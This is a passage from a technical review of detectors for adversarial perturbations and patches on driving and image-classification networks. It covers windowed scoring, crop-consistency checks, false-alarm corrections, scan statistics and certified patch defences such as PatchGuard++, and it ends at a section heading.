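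A detector can also compare each window with the rest of its own image. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) does this in a defence against patches that hide objects from a car's object detection model. It gives each region a suspicion score and sets the threshold at

$$\tilde{x} + \lambda Q$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the median score in that image, $Q$ is the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the scores), and $\lambda$ is a constant that the developers tune. The threshold rises automatically in images where the clean regions already have high or widely spread scores. In the edge detector, low scores are suspicious, so the threshold would be $\tilde{x} - \lambda Q$.

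Subtracting the image's own average score helps more when more of the variation is shared across the whole image. If window scores have a standard deviation of 1 and every pair has a correlation of $\rho$, the subtraction leaves a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A local rise of 4 is then 4.2 standard deviations if $\rho$ is 0.1, and 5.7 if it is 0.5.

An attack on the full image can shift every window, and the median moves with them. A detector that compares windows only with each other could therefore miss the attacks that the original detector catches, so it would also have to keep the whole-image threshold. The comparison also works poorly for an image that is half sky and half trees, where the interquartile range is wide even without an attack.

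### From a map of alarms to one decision

The map may be enough for a planning system that can rely less on one part of the scene. If the system needs a single answer, the simplest rule is to raise an alarm when the detector flags any window, which is equivalent to max pooling over the window scores.

Requiring a minimum number of suspicious windows would stop a single unusual clean window from raising the alarm. A stricter rule would also require those windows to share a side. In a 4 by 8 grid, only 52 of the 496 possible pairs of windows do, so two false alarms produced by chance alone would be neighbours about 10% of the time. In practice the gain would be smaller, since one large tree can trigger several neighbouring windows. The rule would also miss an attack that fits inside one window, unless the windows overlap.

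Research on image quality offers some compromises between the mean and the maximum. In *A Comparative Study of Quality and Content-Based Spatial Pooling Strategies*, Temel and AlRegib (2018) compared ways of pooling maps of local quality, including SSIM maps, and proposed a weighted combination of percentiles. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) also covers the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the local values divided by their mean. Both works are about predicting image quality, so their results don't show which rule would detect attacks best.

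A detector could use the idea by averaging only the lowest 10% of the SSIM values, without using windows. This would dilute a local attack less than averaging all of them would. But it would ignore where the low values are, and a compact cluster of them is more suspicious than the same number scattered over the image.

### Running the network on separate crops

A detector could cut out parts of the image and run the network on each, instead of running it once on the whole image. A single run lets the detector examine the same maps that the car uses, whereas running the network on crops produces new maps from less context and lets the detector check whether the network's outputs change.

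*Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector built on this principle. This is the spatial consistency check that performed poorly on local attacks in Nakka and Salzmann's comparison. It picks a random crop of 512 by 512 pixels and a second shifted by between 32 and 64 pixels in each direction. The network segments each crop separately, and the detector compares the labels in their overlap, which covers 77% to 88% of each crop.

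It measures agreement by the mean intersection over union (mIoU). If $n_{ij}$ is the number of pixels that the network assigns to class $i$ in one crop and class $j$ in the other, then

$$\mathrm{mIoU} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{cls}}}\sum_i \frac{n_{ii}}{\sum_j n_{ij} + \sum_j n_{ji} - n_{ii}}$$

where $n_{\text{cls}}$ is the number of classes. For example, suppose that out of 100 shared pixels, 80 are road in both crops, 10 are car in both, and the other 10 are road in one crop and car in the other, five each way. The value is 80/90 for road and 10/20 for car, so the mIoU is 0.69, even though 90% of the labels agree. Small classes count as much as large ones, which makes the measure more sensitive to small objects than a plain share of matching pixels.

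This advantage may disappear when an object vanishes completely. Xiao and colleagues count the classes "appearing in both" areas. If 85 pixels are road in both crops, and the other 15 are car in one crop and road in the other, the car class is left out under a literal reading and the score is 0.85. Counting the car class as zero would lower the score to 0.43.

The detector repeats the comparison for $K$ random pairs and averages the results. On Cityscapes, Xiao and colleagues flagged an image as attacked if its average fell below the lowest agreement found on clean images. They tested two segmentation networks, DRN and DLA, on two driving datasets, Cityscapes and BDD100K, with 500 attacked images for each setting. The attacks changed the entire segmentation map, for instance into a picture of Hello Kitty or a street without cars. The table shows the AUROC for one of their two attack methods,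 Houdini. A range means the result depended on the target picture.

| Dataset and network | 1 pair | 5 pairs | 10 pairs | 50 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, DRN | 0.92–0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cityscapes, DLA | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BDD100K, DRN | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BDD100K, DLA | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Varying the crop size at random between 384 and 512 pixels made detection with a single pair slightly less reliable. The AUROC for DRN on Cityscapes fell to between 0.88 and 0.91, but returned to at least 0.99 with five pairs. Xiao and colleagues, who had trained both networks on 512-pixel crops, avoided smaller crops because these made the segmentation worse even on clean images. Klingner and colleagues trained their network on crops of 192 by 640 pixels, so running it on pieces of 48 by 80 pixels would probably produce poor maps with or without an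 attack.

### Why crops can break an attack and still miss it

The attacker optimises the perturbation for the full image. A crop contains only part of the perturbation and gives the network different context, so the attack may fail or produce different errors. The effect should be strongest for attacks that depend on distant context. If noise on the road makes the network miss a car 100 pixels away, the network should recognise the car again in a crop that contains the car but not the noise.

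But the detector flags this only if the two crops get different labels. Crops that overlap by more than three quarters usually contain the same noise, so either both show the car or both miss it, and their labels agree. A larger shift would separate the noise from the car more often, but it would also shrink the area the crops share. Comparing each crop with the full-image result would avoid this trade-off, but the loss of context would cause more disagreement on clean images too.

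Averaging over pairs also brings back dilution. It suits whole-image attacks, because every pair contains evidence and more pairs reduce the random error, but a local attack affects only some of the pairs. On Cityscapes images at their original size of 1,024 by 2,048 pixels, a small object at the centre would lie in the shared area of about 32% of the pairs, compared with about 10% for an object halfway up the image and 200 pixels from its left edge. If the attack lowers the mIoU of those pairs by 0.3, the average falls by about 0.1 for the central object and 0.03 for the other. More pairs make the average more precise but don't increase this drop. Using the lowest mIoU among the pairs instead would avoid the dilution, but one difficult clean crop could then cause a false alarm.

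Xiao and colleagues also computed a local measure that avoids this averaging. For each pixel, they took $K$ random crops containing it, found the share of crops in which the network chose each class, and computed the entropy of those shares with the same formula that Maag and Fischer apply to class probabilities. A pixel that the network labels road in 40 of 50 crops and car in the other 10 has an entropy of 0.50. On clean images, the entropy was high mainly along the outlines of objects, and attacked images had higher entropy overall. They used these maps to motivate the detector, which then reduces each image to one number. A natural patch-by-patch version would average the entropy inside windows and use thresholds that allow for the high entropy along outlines in clean images.

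Crops also require much more computation. Checking fifty pairs takes 100 runs of the network, each on an eighth of a full-size Cityscapes image. If the running time is proportional to the number of pixels, the check takes 12.5 times as long as segmenting the image once, or 1.25 times as long with five pairs.

### The closest experiment so far

No one appears to have run any other whole-image detector on windows without further changes either. The closest experiment, in *A Random-patch based Defense Strategy Against Physical Attacks for Face Recognition Systems* (Xie, Luo and Lu, 2023), compared attack-detecting networks trained on whole photographs of faces with networks of the same design trained on nine windows. The attacks were visible patterns on a hat or a pair of glasses. The nine-window version enlarges each window to the full input size and rejects the photograph if any window looks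 attacked.

Across three network designs, the whole-image detectors missed at most 0.19% of ordinary attacks and rejected at most 0.19% of clean photographs, so there was almost no room for improvement. The nine-window detectors missed none of these attacks and rejected at most 0.57% of clean photographs, or three out of 526.

The detectors' results differed when Xie and colleagues created the attacks against face recognition networks not used for the training data. The whole-image detector missed 3% of the hat attacks on one network and 16% on another, while both nine-window versions, one with equal windows and one with random boundaries, missed none. This is encouraging, but the pooling may not be the cause. Each training photograph supplied six windows, and enlarging them made the pattern easier to see. The faces were also aligned, so each window always showed roughly the same features,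 unlike a window in a street scene. None of the attacks used faint noise.

More recent methods use local regions in other ways. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) slides a mask over the image and measures the entropy of the classifier's confidence. Chen and colleagues' method already matches individual objects before computing its score, so it could report each unmatched object as a local alarm.

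Some other whole-image detectors would be easy to convert. Maag and Fischer start with an entropy value for every pixel, and in their example the entropy is higher in the attacked regions. A detector could average these values within each window, but this would not help where the network is confidently wrong. Corbino proposes extending his detector to colour images and unusual sensor layouts, but he doesn't mention windows. Because his score is relative to the overall brightness, ordinary camera noise in a dark window could look like an attack. The detector would again need thresholds that depend on the content.

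## How many false alarms does checking every patch cost?

Each window that a detector tests gives a clean image another chance to raise an alarm. Let α be the probability that a clean window raises one. If an image has $m$ independent windows, the probability of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^m$$

With the 32 windows of a KITTI image and a rate of 5% per window, about 81% of clean images would raise an alarm. To keep the rate at 5% for the whole image, each window can have a false alarm rate of only

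$$\alpha = 1 - 0.95^{1/32} \approx 0.16\%$$

In the earlier 32-window model, where clean window scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, this raises the threshold for a window from 1.64 to 2.95.

The correction is essential if one suspicious window makes the car discard the whole frame. It matters less if the planning system only reduces the weight it gives to the flagged region. With a 5% false-alarm rate per window, the system would wrongly do this for about 5% of the scene at any moment, which may be tolerable.

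### Correcting for many windows

The Bonferroni correction divides the false-alarm rate allowed for the whole image by the number of windows. For 32 windows this gives 0.156%, slightly stricter than the exact value for independent windows. But the correction works for any kind of dependence between windows, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities.

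This correction can be much stricter than necessary. If all 32 windows always raised false alarms together, a 5% rate per window would also be 5% per image, and no correction would be needed. Real windows sometimes, but not always, raise false alarms together, and overlapping windows are strongly correlated because they share pixels.

The table applies the correction to the three window layouts described earlier. The attack is the size of one window and adds 4 to the score of a window that contains all of it. The detection rates count only the window that contains most of the attack.

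| Step between windows | Windows | Rate per window | Threshold | Detection, attack fills a window | Detection, worst position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A full window | 32 | 0.156% | 2.95 | 85% | 3% |
| Half a window | 105 | 0.048% | 3.30 | 76% | 15% |
| A quarter of a window | 377 | 0.013% | 3.65 | 64% | 28% |

More overlap makes the detector less dependent on where the attack falls, but the stricter threshold makes it miss some of the easy cases. The Bonferroni correction overstates this loss because 377 overlapping windows behave like a smaller number of independent ones.

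A designer can avoid the problem by taking the highest window score from each clean image and setting the threshold so that 5% of these maxima exceed it. This accounts for any correlation between windows, because the maxima come from real images, whose windows are already correlated.

Setting a separate threshold for each window position takes far more data. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) discusses a method that measures how unusual a new score is by ranking it among $n$ clean ones. The resulting p-value can never be smaller than $1/(n+1)$, so a false-alarm rate of 0.16% requires at least 624 clean images for each position. KITTI-2015 has 200. Even with 624, the threshold would depend on the single most extreme image. Having ten clean scores above each threshold would take about 6,250 images.

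A compromise is to measure each score in standard deviations from the clean average for its position, and then calibrate only the maximum. Estimating averages and standard deviations takes much less data than estimating extreme thresholds. Using different images for the two steps is preferable, because the standardised scores then behave as they would on new images.

### When does the maximum beat the mean?

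The first two columns of results below compare the maximum and the mean at the same false alarm rate, 5% per image. The last column shows a detector that runs both tests at 2.5% each and raises an alarm if either does, which keeps its total rate at or below 5%.

| Attack | Mean | Maximum | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One window raised by 4 | 17% | 86% | 82% |
| Six windows raised by 2 | 68% | 69% | 76% |
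| All 32 windows raised by 0.5 | 88% | 21% | 82% |

Under these assumptions, patch-by-patch testing helps against local attacks because the maximum over windows avoids the dilution, even though it must exceed a stricter threshold. It hurts against weak attacks on the full image because no single window stands out and the maximum doesn't use the slight rise across all of them.

For each of these two attacks, running both tests does only four to six percentage points worse than running the better one alone. When the attack covers six windows, the combination beats both single tests, because each catches some images the other misses. A designer who adds windows to an existing detector should therefore keep the whole-image score.

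In *RealStats*, Zisman and Shaham (2026) compared the same two kinds of rule for detecting AI-generated images. They applied several tests to each image and combined the p-values, either by averaging them or by taking the smallest and correcting it with the formula above. Taking the smallest gave a mean AUROC of 0.775, compared with 0.756 for averaging. This difference is small next to the variation between image generators (a standard deviation of about 0.13). They also selected tests that were nearly independent on real images, whereas the windows a detector checks in a street scene are not independent.

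The advantage of the maximum depends heavily on how often clean windows score very high. If the window scores instead follow an exponential distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, very high scores are more common, and the threshold for a window rises from 2.95 to 5.44. The maximum then catches 13% of attacks that raise one window's score by 4, while the mean catches 15%. If a few clean windows of trees have extreme scores, checking windows separately may not help until the detector corrects for what each window shows.

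The maximum is also more sensitive to changes in conditions. If new weather makes the standard deviation of clean window scores 10% larger, the mean's false alarm rate rises from 5% to about 7%, while the maximum's rises to 11%. Zisman and Shaham tested this kind of mismatch by calibrating their method on 1,000 photographs of faces from one dataset and applying it to 30,000 from another. The p-values of real photographs were no longer evenly distributed, so a nominal 5% threshold would not have given 5% false alarms. The AUROC was still 0.79, which shows that a detector can still separate two groups fairly well when its threshold is wrong.

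### Scan statistics

Statisticians have long studied how to find a local signal of unknown size and position. One method is the scan statistic, which is the highest score over many possible windows. *Learning Patterns for Detection with Multiscale Scan Statistics* (2018) describes the simplest version for images, which slides a square over the image and takes the highest score. Kulldorff's version is used to find clusters of cases, such as disease cases, on a map. As Northern Kentucky University's *Kulldorff's Spatial Scan Statistic* explains, it tests windows of different sizes, with random simulations to check whether the most unusual one could be due to chance.

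Using several sizes creates a new problem, which Chan and Walther (2011), in *Detection with the scan and the average likelihood ratio*, analysed for a row of $n$ noisy measurements. Some unknown stretch $I$ of the row may have a raised mean. For each possible stretch containing $|I|$ measurements, the scan computes

$$Y(I) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|I|}}\sum_{i\in I} Y_i$$

and takes the largest absolute value. There are $n$ separate stretches of length one, and the highest of their scores is typically around $\sqrt{2\log n}$ even without a signal. Long stretches overlap so much that they amount to only a few independent tests, and would need a much lower threshold. But the scan has one threshold for all lengths, and the short stretches determine it.

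With 10,000 measurements, the scan needs a score of about 4.3 to detect a signal. For a stretch of 100 measurements, the best possible test would need only about 3.0. The scan is therefore close to optimal for the shortest signals but loses power on longer ones.

Chan and Walther describe two remedies. One subtracts a penalty from each score, with larger penalties for shorter stretches. The other groups the stretches by length and gives each group its own threshold. Both make the scan optimal for signals of any length when $n$ is large. *Optimal Inference with a Multidimensional Multiscale Statistic* (2018) proves a similar result for more than one dimension, so the idea also applies to images.

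The three window sizes considered earlier give 8 large, 32 medium and 128 small windows. With a Bonferroni correction for all 168, every window has a threshold of 3.43. If the designer instead divides the 5% equally among the three sizes, the threshold falls to 2.87 for large windows and rises to 3.65 for small ones. The detector then catches 87% of attacks that raise one large window by 4, up from 71%, but only 64% of attacks that raise one small window by the same amount, down from 71%.

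The largest window can also be the whole image, so the detector in the table that combined the mean and the maximum is a scan with two window sizes.

### Higher criticism

Another approach counts how many windows are somewhat suspicious. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, trace it to a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a colleague points out that chance alone would produce about 12.5. Tukey proposed comparing the share of significant tests, $F$, with the share expected by chance:

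$$\mathrm{HC}_{0.05} = \frac{\sqrt{m}\,(F-0.05)}{\sqrt{0.05\times 0.95}}$$

He suggested treating a value of 2 or more as evidence of a real effect. With 32 windows, the value reaches 2 when at least five windows exceed the 5% threshold, which would happen in about 2% of clean images if the windows were independent.

A count at one level still misses some obvious attacks. If an attack raises a single window by 4, four clean windows would also have to exceed the threshold by chance, so this rule would catch only about 7% of such attacks. Donoho and Jin therefore compute the value for many levels and take the highest:

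$$\mathrm{HC}^* = \max_{0<\alpha\le\alpha_0} \frac{\sqrt{m}\,(F_\alpha-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}}$$

$F_\alpha$ is the share of windows that are significant at level α, and $\alpha_0$ is the most lenient level considered. One extreme window is enough to produce a high value at very strict levels, while it takes many slightly raised windows at lenient levels.

Donoho and Jin proved that, for a large number of independent tests, higher criticism succeeds wherever the best possible test does, and using it doesn't require knowing how many tests contain a signal or how strong the signal is. The maximum does equally well only if at most about $m^{1/4}$ of the $m$ tests contain a signal. Between about $m^{1/4}$ and $\sqrt{m}$, the maximum needs a stronger signal than higher criticism does. Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2010), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, found the same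 boundaries in regression problems. They also showed that analysis of variance, which pools all the effects into one test, is close to optimal when more than about $\sqrt{m}$ effects are present.

For 32 windows, these boundaries are at about 2.4 and 5.7 attacked windows. They are only a rough guide, since the proofs concern very large numbers of tests, but they suggest using the maximum for one or two attacked windows, higher criticism for three to five, and the mean for six or more.

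Higher criticism is less suitable for street scenes for two reasons. It doesn't use the positions of the suspicious windows, although those from a local attack should be next to each other. Its theory also assumes that the tests are independent, but a tree-lined street could easily make many windows moderately suspicious at once. Calibrating it on clean images would keep the false alarm rate correct, but would require a higher threshold, so the detector would miss more attacks.

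### What do more false alarms buy?

A designer can also detect more attacks by accepting more false alarms. When Klingner and colleagues allowed a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%, their detector caught about 90% of FGSM attacks at ε = 4 on KITTI, up from 42%, though they considered 20% impractical.

This gain is larger than one would expect if clean and attacked scores were both normally distributed with the same spread. In that case, a detector that caught 42% at the lower false-alarm rate would reach only 73% at the higher one. A few clean images with unusually poor agreement between their edges could explain the difference, since they would force the designer to set a strict threshold. The attacked scores may also vary less than the clean ones.

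In the window model, the same increase in the whole image's false-alarm rate, to 20%, would raise the maximum's detection rate from 86% to 95% when one window is raised by 4, and from 21% to 56% when all windows are raised by 0.5. Because the 20% applies to all the windows together, each window can have a false-alarm rate of only about 0.7%. If each window had a rate of 20%, virtually every clean image would trigger an alarm.

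*Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals* (Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath, 2020) measured the trade-off for perturbations that were actually local. Its detector smooths the image, subtracts the result from the original, and passes the remaining fine detail to a small network that gives one score for the whole image. The attacks used PGD confined to a rectangle with sides of 4 to 8 pixels in CIFAR-10's 32-by-32-pixel images. The last column shows the false alarm rate at a threshold that catches 95% of the attacks.

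| Largest change allowed | Attack succeeds | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16% | 26% |
| 16 | 26% | 7% |
| 64 | 63% | 0.03% |
| No limit | 82% | 0.00% |

Detecting visible patches adds almost no false alarms, while detecting faint local noise adds many. The faint attacks also succeed less often, so missing them does less harm here. But Nakka and Salzmann's attacks showed that faint local noise can be much more effective on larger images or in segmentation networks.

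The near-perfect results for unlimited patches are averages over random positions. Arvinte and colleagues also considered an attacker who tries many positions and needs only one that escapes detection. To make this harder, their detector can also flag any image where the classifier's top two class scores are too close. With the default minimum gap between the scores, the detector caught the patch at every position tried in only 8% of 200 images. With a larger minimum gap, it did so in about half of them, but the false alarm rate rose to 17% because the top two scores are also close for some clean images.

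Multiple testing helps an attacker, who can try many patch positions and needs only one miss. A patch of 6 by 6 pixels has about 700 possible positions in such an image. If misses were independent, a miss rate of 0.4% at each position would leave only about 6% of images fully protected. Real misses probably cluster in certain images and positions, so the miss rate could be higher than 0.4% with the same share of images protected. An average detection rate of 99% or more can therefore give little protection against an attacker who can keep trying.

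### When is an alarm about noise false?

Researchers normally measure false alarm rates on clean images, but cameras also produce noisy ones. Klingner and colleagues' detector flagged 49% of KITTI images with random Gaussian noise of ε = 4, which is higher than its detection rate for any of the three attacks at that strength. The kind of noise mattered as much as its strength. At ε = 8, the detector flagged 96% of images with Gaussian noise but only 12% of those with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white.

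Whether these alarms are false depends on what the detector is for. If it is meant to reveal tampering, they are all false. But Klingner and colleagues want to warn a planning system that the network's output is unreliable, and noise can also make it unreliable. For that purpose, an alarm is false only if the segmentation and depth maps are still good enough to drive by. A suitable test would measure the accuracy of the maps for each noisy image and count alarms separately for accurate and inaccurate maps.

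If the maps remain usable, noise could cause most of the false alarms. Suppose a car spends 10% of its time in dim light, where the camera adds noise of this strength. If the detector flags 49% of those frames and 5% of the others, the overall false alarm rate would be 9.4%, and more than half of the alarms would come from dim light.

Wang, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-Frequency Discriminability for Revealing Adversarial Perturbations*, acknowledge that harmless noise and compression can trigger their detector. The detector splits an image into patterns of different fineness and position, then uses a trained classifier to label the image clean or adversarial based on the strengths of those patterns. To reduce false alarms, they added noisy and compressed images to the training data, labelled as clean. The table gives false alarm rates calculated from their accuracy figures, assuming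 equal numbers of harmless and attacked images.

| Harmless images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6% | 12% |
| Gaussian noise | 7% | 17% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 16% | 17% |
| Compression | 1% | 9% |

The detector still caught at least 92% of attacks in every case, so it can distinguish adversarial perturbations from harmless noise to some extent. But Wang and colleagues give no comparable results for a detector trained without the noisy images, which makes it hard to tell how much the extra training helped. Even the 12% false-alarm rate on clean photographs is more than twice the rate Klingner and colleagues allowed.

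The edge detector has no training step of this kind, but its designer could include noisy images when setting the thresholds. Noise of ε = 4 triggers more alarms than FGSM, BIM or PGD at the same strength, so if the thresholds were strict enough to avoid flagging the noise, the detector would probably miss nearly all of these weak attacks.

The content of the training images matters even more. Wang and colleagues trained their detector on one collection of face photographs and tested it on the varied photographs of ImageNet. Their accuracy figures imply false alarms on about 82% of clean images. When they trained on ImageNet and tested on faces, the rate was only about 0.1%. A detector that checks windows could also raise many false alarms if it learned what is normal from road and sky and was then applied to trees.

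### From percentages to alarms per second

At 20 frames a second, a 5% false alarm rate produces 3,600 false alarms an hour. If a car tested 32 windows per frame at 5% each, without correcting for the number of tests, it would flag 32 clean windows a second.

Most alarms would be false even with a good detector, because attacks are presumably rare. Suppose one frame in 10,000 is attacked, and the detector catches 90% of attacked frames but also flags 5% of clean ones. Fewer than two in every 1,000 alarms would be real. A car that braked at each alarm would be unusable, so the response would have to be mild, such as relying more on another sensor.

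To average one false alarm an hour, the detector could flag only one in 72,000 clean frames. In the window model, this raises the threshold for each of the 32 windows to about 4.9, and the maximum catches only 18% of attacks that raise one window by 4. At the same false-alarm rate, the mean catches 9% of attacks that raise every window by 0.5. Setting such a threshold from data would also take more than 72,000 independent clean images, and consecutive video frames are far from independent.

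Waiting for several suspicious frames in a row before raising an alarm could help. If frames were independent, three false alarms in a row at 5% each would occur about once every seven minutes. But a tree that triggers an alarm in one frame will probably trigger another in the next, just as an adversarial sticker would. The benefit of waiting therefore depends on how much longer real alarms last than false ones. A designer could measure how long false alarms last on ordinary driving video.

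## How well do detectors built to find local patches work?

Several research groups have built detectors specifically for adversarial patches. Of the methods that have been tested, these are the most similar to patch-by-patch detection, because they also look for evidence in one part of the image. Some search for regions that produce unusually strong activity in the network. Others cover one region at a time and check whether the output changes, which can prove that any patch up to a certain size will be detected if it changes the output. A recent detector for robots uses the network's internal activity directly.

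### Searching for unusually strong activity

An adversarial patch has to outweigh the rest of the image from a small area, so it often produces strong activity in the network's first layers. *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) describes an earlier detector, Themis, that searches for this activity in much the same way as patch-by-patch detection. Themis slides a window over the first layer's output and looks for places where a large share of the values are high. It then covers the matching part of the image and raises an alarm if the network's output changes. This second step should prevent many false alarms, since covering a busy but harmless part of a photograph usually doesn't change the output.

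Other early detectors located the patch differently. Jujutsu finds the region that most influences the output, copies it into other images, and checks whether they then get the same label. It detected about 96% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 3.3% of clean ones. PatchZero uses a trained network to mark the pixels that belong to a patch and then blanks them out, but it can miss patches that resemble their background.

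Themis needs a fixed limit for what counts as a high value, and the best limit depends on the dataset, the network and the attack. SpaNN uses many limits and examines how the picture changes from one to the next:

1. Add up the first layer's output over all its channels to get a single map $M$.
2. Choose a threshold $\beta$ between 0 and 1 and mark every position where $M_{ij} \ge \beta \max(M)$.
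3. Group neighbouring marked positions into clusters, discarding groups of fewer than four.
4. Record the number of marked positions, the number of clusters, the average distance between points in a cluster, and how much that distance varies between clusters.
5. Repeat this for 20 thresholds from 0 to 0.95, which gives four curves of 20 values each.
6. Feed the curves into a small neural network that outputs a score between 0 and 1.

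For example, suppose ordinary details produce values of up to 4 and a patch produces values of up to 10. At $\beta = 0.5$, the limit is 2 in the clean image, which leaves many scattered positions marked, and 5 in the attacked image, which leaves only the patch marked. As $\beta$ rises, the number of marked positions drops much earlier in the attacked image. Byrd Victorica and colleagues saw this earlier drop in all four of their datasets, whether an image contained one patch or several.

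### SpaNN's results with one, two and four patches

Byrd Victorica and colleagues trained SpaNN only on clean images and images with a single attack patch, then tested it on images with more than one. On ImageNet, they optimised each patch for the image it appeared in. Each patch measured 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the image. On INRIA, a set of photographs of people, the patches were meant to hide people from an object detection model. The table shows accuracy on equal numbers of clean and successfully attacked images.

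| Dataset and patches | SpaNN | Themis | Jedi | NAPGuard | ObjectSeeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA, one | 90% | 88% | 69% | 66% | 67% |
| INRIA, two | 95% | 93% | 62% | 70% | 60% |
| ImageNet, one | 97% | 98% | 89% | 70% | – |
| ImageNet, two | 97% | 64% | 83% | 76% | – |
| ImageNet, four | 97% | 58% | 80% | 89% | – |

Jedi looks for areas with irregular pixel values, and NAPGuard is an object detection model trained to recognise patches as objects. ObjectSeeker, which works only for object detection, covers the part of the image on one side of a line, repeats this with many lines, and checks whether new objects appear among the detections.

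With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the miss rate and the false alarm rate add up to twice the error rate. For SpaNN on ImageNet, this sum is 6.7 percentage points with one or two patches and 5.3 with four. If the errors were split evenly between the two types, SpaNN would catch about 97% of attacks and flag about 3% of clean images, much like Jujutsu. On INRIA, the sum is 20 points with one patch, so if SpaNN flagged 5% of clean images, it would miss about 15% of attacks.

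Themis was slightly better than SpaNN at finding a single patch on ImageNet, but its accuracy dropped to 64% with two patches. When Themis covers one patch, the other probably still controls the output, so the output doesn't change and Themis misses the attack. SpaNN doesn't check the output, so it can also detect patches that fail to fool the network. With one patch on ImageNet, its accuracy on failed attacks was 96%, compared with 59% for Themis and 50%, or chance, for Jedi.

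The INRIA results are less certain. Byrd Victorica and colleagues used a natural-looking patch that SpaNN had not seen in training, and it fooled the object detection model on only 23% of the 288 test images. SpaNN's lead over Themis with one patch was about three images out of 132.

SpaNN's main limitation is that it needs retraining for each new network and dataset. Replacing the attacked images in its training data with random inputs lowered overall accuracy with one patch only from 97% to 94% on ImageNet. On the VOC photographs, with the natural-looking patch, accuracy fell from about 85% to 72%.

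### Covering regions and predicting again

SpaNN's accuracy was measured on the patches its developers tried, so another patch might escape it. A certified detector instead comes with a proof that covers every patch up to a stated size. *PatchGuard++* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) describes such a detector for image classifiers.

PatchGuard++ uses a network whose features each depend on only a small area of the image, called the receptive field. A patch can therefore alter only the features whose receptive fields it touches. The detector first computes the network's ordinary prediction, $\bar y_0$. Then it slides a mask over the map of features, sets the features under the mask to zero, and lets the network predict again. For each mask position $w$, this gives a label $\bar y_w$ and a confidence $\bar c_w$. The detector raises an alarm if, for any position,

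$$\bar y_w \neq \bar y_0 \quad\text{and}\quad \bar c_w > \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a confidence threshold. It ignores masked predictions with lower confidence.

The mask has to be large enough to hide every feature that the patch can alter. Along one side of the image, suppose the receptive field is $r$ pixels wide and moves by $s$ pixels (the stride) from one feature to the next. Feature $k$ then sees pixels $ks$ to $ks + r - 1$. A patch that covers pixels $a$ to $a + p - 1$ touches this range only if

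$$a - r + 1 \;\le\; ks \;\le\; a + p - 1$$

This interval contains $p + r - 1$ whole numbers, and at most

$$\left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

of them are multiples of $s$. This is the width of the mask in features.

For example, a square patch covering 2% of a 224-by-224-pixel image is 32 pixels wide, and Xiang and Mittal's network has a receptive field of 33 pixels. With a stride of 8, the mask has to be $(32 + 33 - 1)/8 = 8$ features wide. The network produces a 24-by-24 grid of features, so the mask has 17 by 17, or 289, possible positions. Covering a patch on 2% of the image therefore requires hiding 64 of the 576 features, or 11%.

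The detector does most of the computation only once, because it masks the features instead of the pixels and repeats only the last step of the network for each mask. An earlier method, Minority Reports, masked the pixels and had to run the entire network for every mask. Han, Xu and colleagues (2021) calculated in *ScaleCert* that Minority Reports would need 36,481 runs for images of this size, or about 49 seconds per image on a fast graphics processor.

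### Why no patch can avoid the alarm

The proof starts from a clean image with a known label, say a stop sign. If every masked prediction is "stop sign" with confidence above $\tau$, PatchGuard++ certifies the image.

Suppose an attacker adds a patch that makes the network output "speed limit". At least one mask position hides every feature the patch altered. The remaining features are the same as those of the clean image under that mask, so the network again predicts "stop sign" with a confidence above $\tau$. Because this prediction differs from "speed limit", the detector raises an alarm. The attacker can't prevent this by choosing different pixels for the patch, because the prediction under that mask doesn't depend on them.

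Even for a certified image, the guarantee does not cover patches that leave the label correct. Such patches may cause no alarm, though they also do little harm. Certification also requires the correct label and the clean image, so it is possible only for test images. It can show how often the guarantee would hold for similar images, but not whether it holds for an image a car's camera has just taken.

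The threshold $\tau$ controls the balance between certification and false alarms. The table shows Xiang and Mittal's ImageNet results for patches covering 2% of the image. Clean accuracy counts any image that raises an alarm as wrong.

| Confidence threshold $\tau$ | Clean accuracy | Certified images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 62.9% | 28.0% |
| 0.7 | 62.7% | 32.0% |
| 0.6 | 62.1% | 35.5% |
| 0.5 | 60.9% | 39.0% |
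| 0.3 | 56.1% | 45.4% |

Lowering $\tau$ from 0.8 to 0.3 increases the share of images certified by 17 percentage points but reduces clean accuracy by seven points. At the lower threshold, more masked predictions count, which helps expose a patch but also produces more disagreements on clean images. On a subset of ImageNet with only ten easily distinguished classes, the detector certified 91.8% of images at $\tau = 0.6$, with a clean accuracy of 96.1%.

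Han and colleagues' detector, ScaleCert, reduces the number of image regions that need to be masked. It keeps only the most active 10% to 20% of positions in an early layer and sets the rest to zero, with the network retrained to work on this reduced input. Parts of the image that don't feed into the remaining positions cannot affect the output, so they need no mask. In one setting, ScaleCert tried only 25 masks and took about 0.2 seconds per image.

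Han and colleagues report that, for patches covering 1% of an ImageNet image, ScaleCert certified 60.4% of images and PatchGuard++ certified 36.3%, at similar clean accuracy. However, *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) classifies ScaleCert's guarantee as not deterministic, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable.

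### The price of certifying more images

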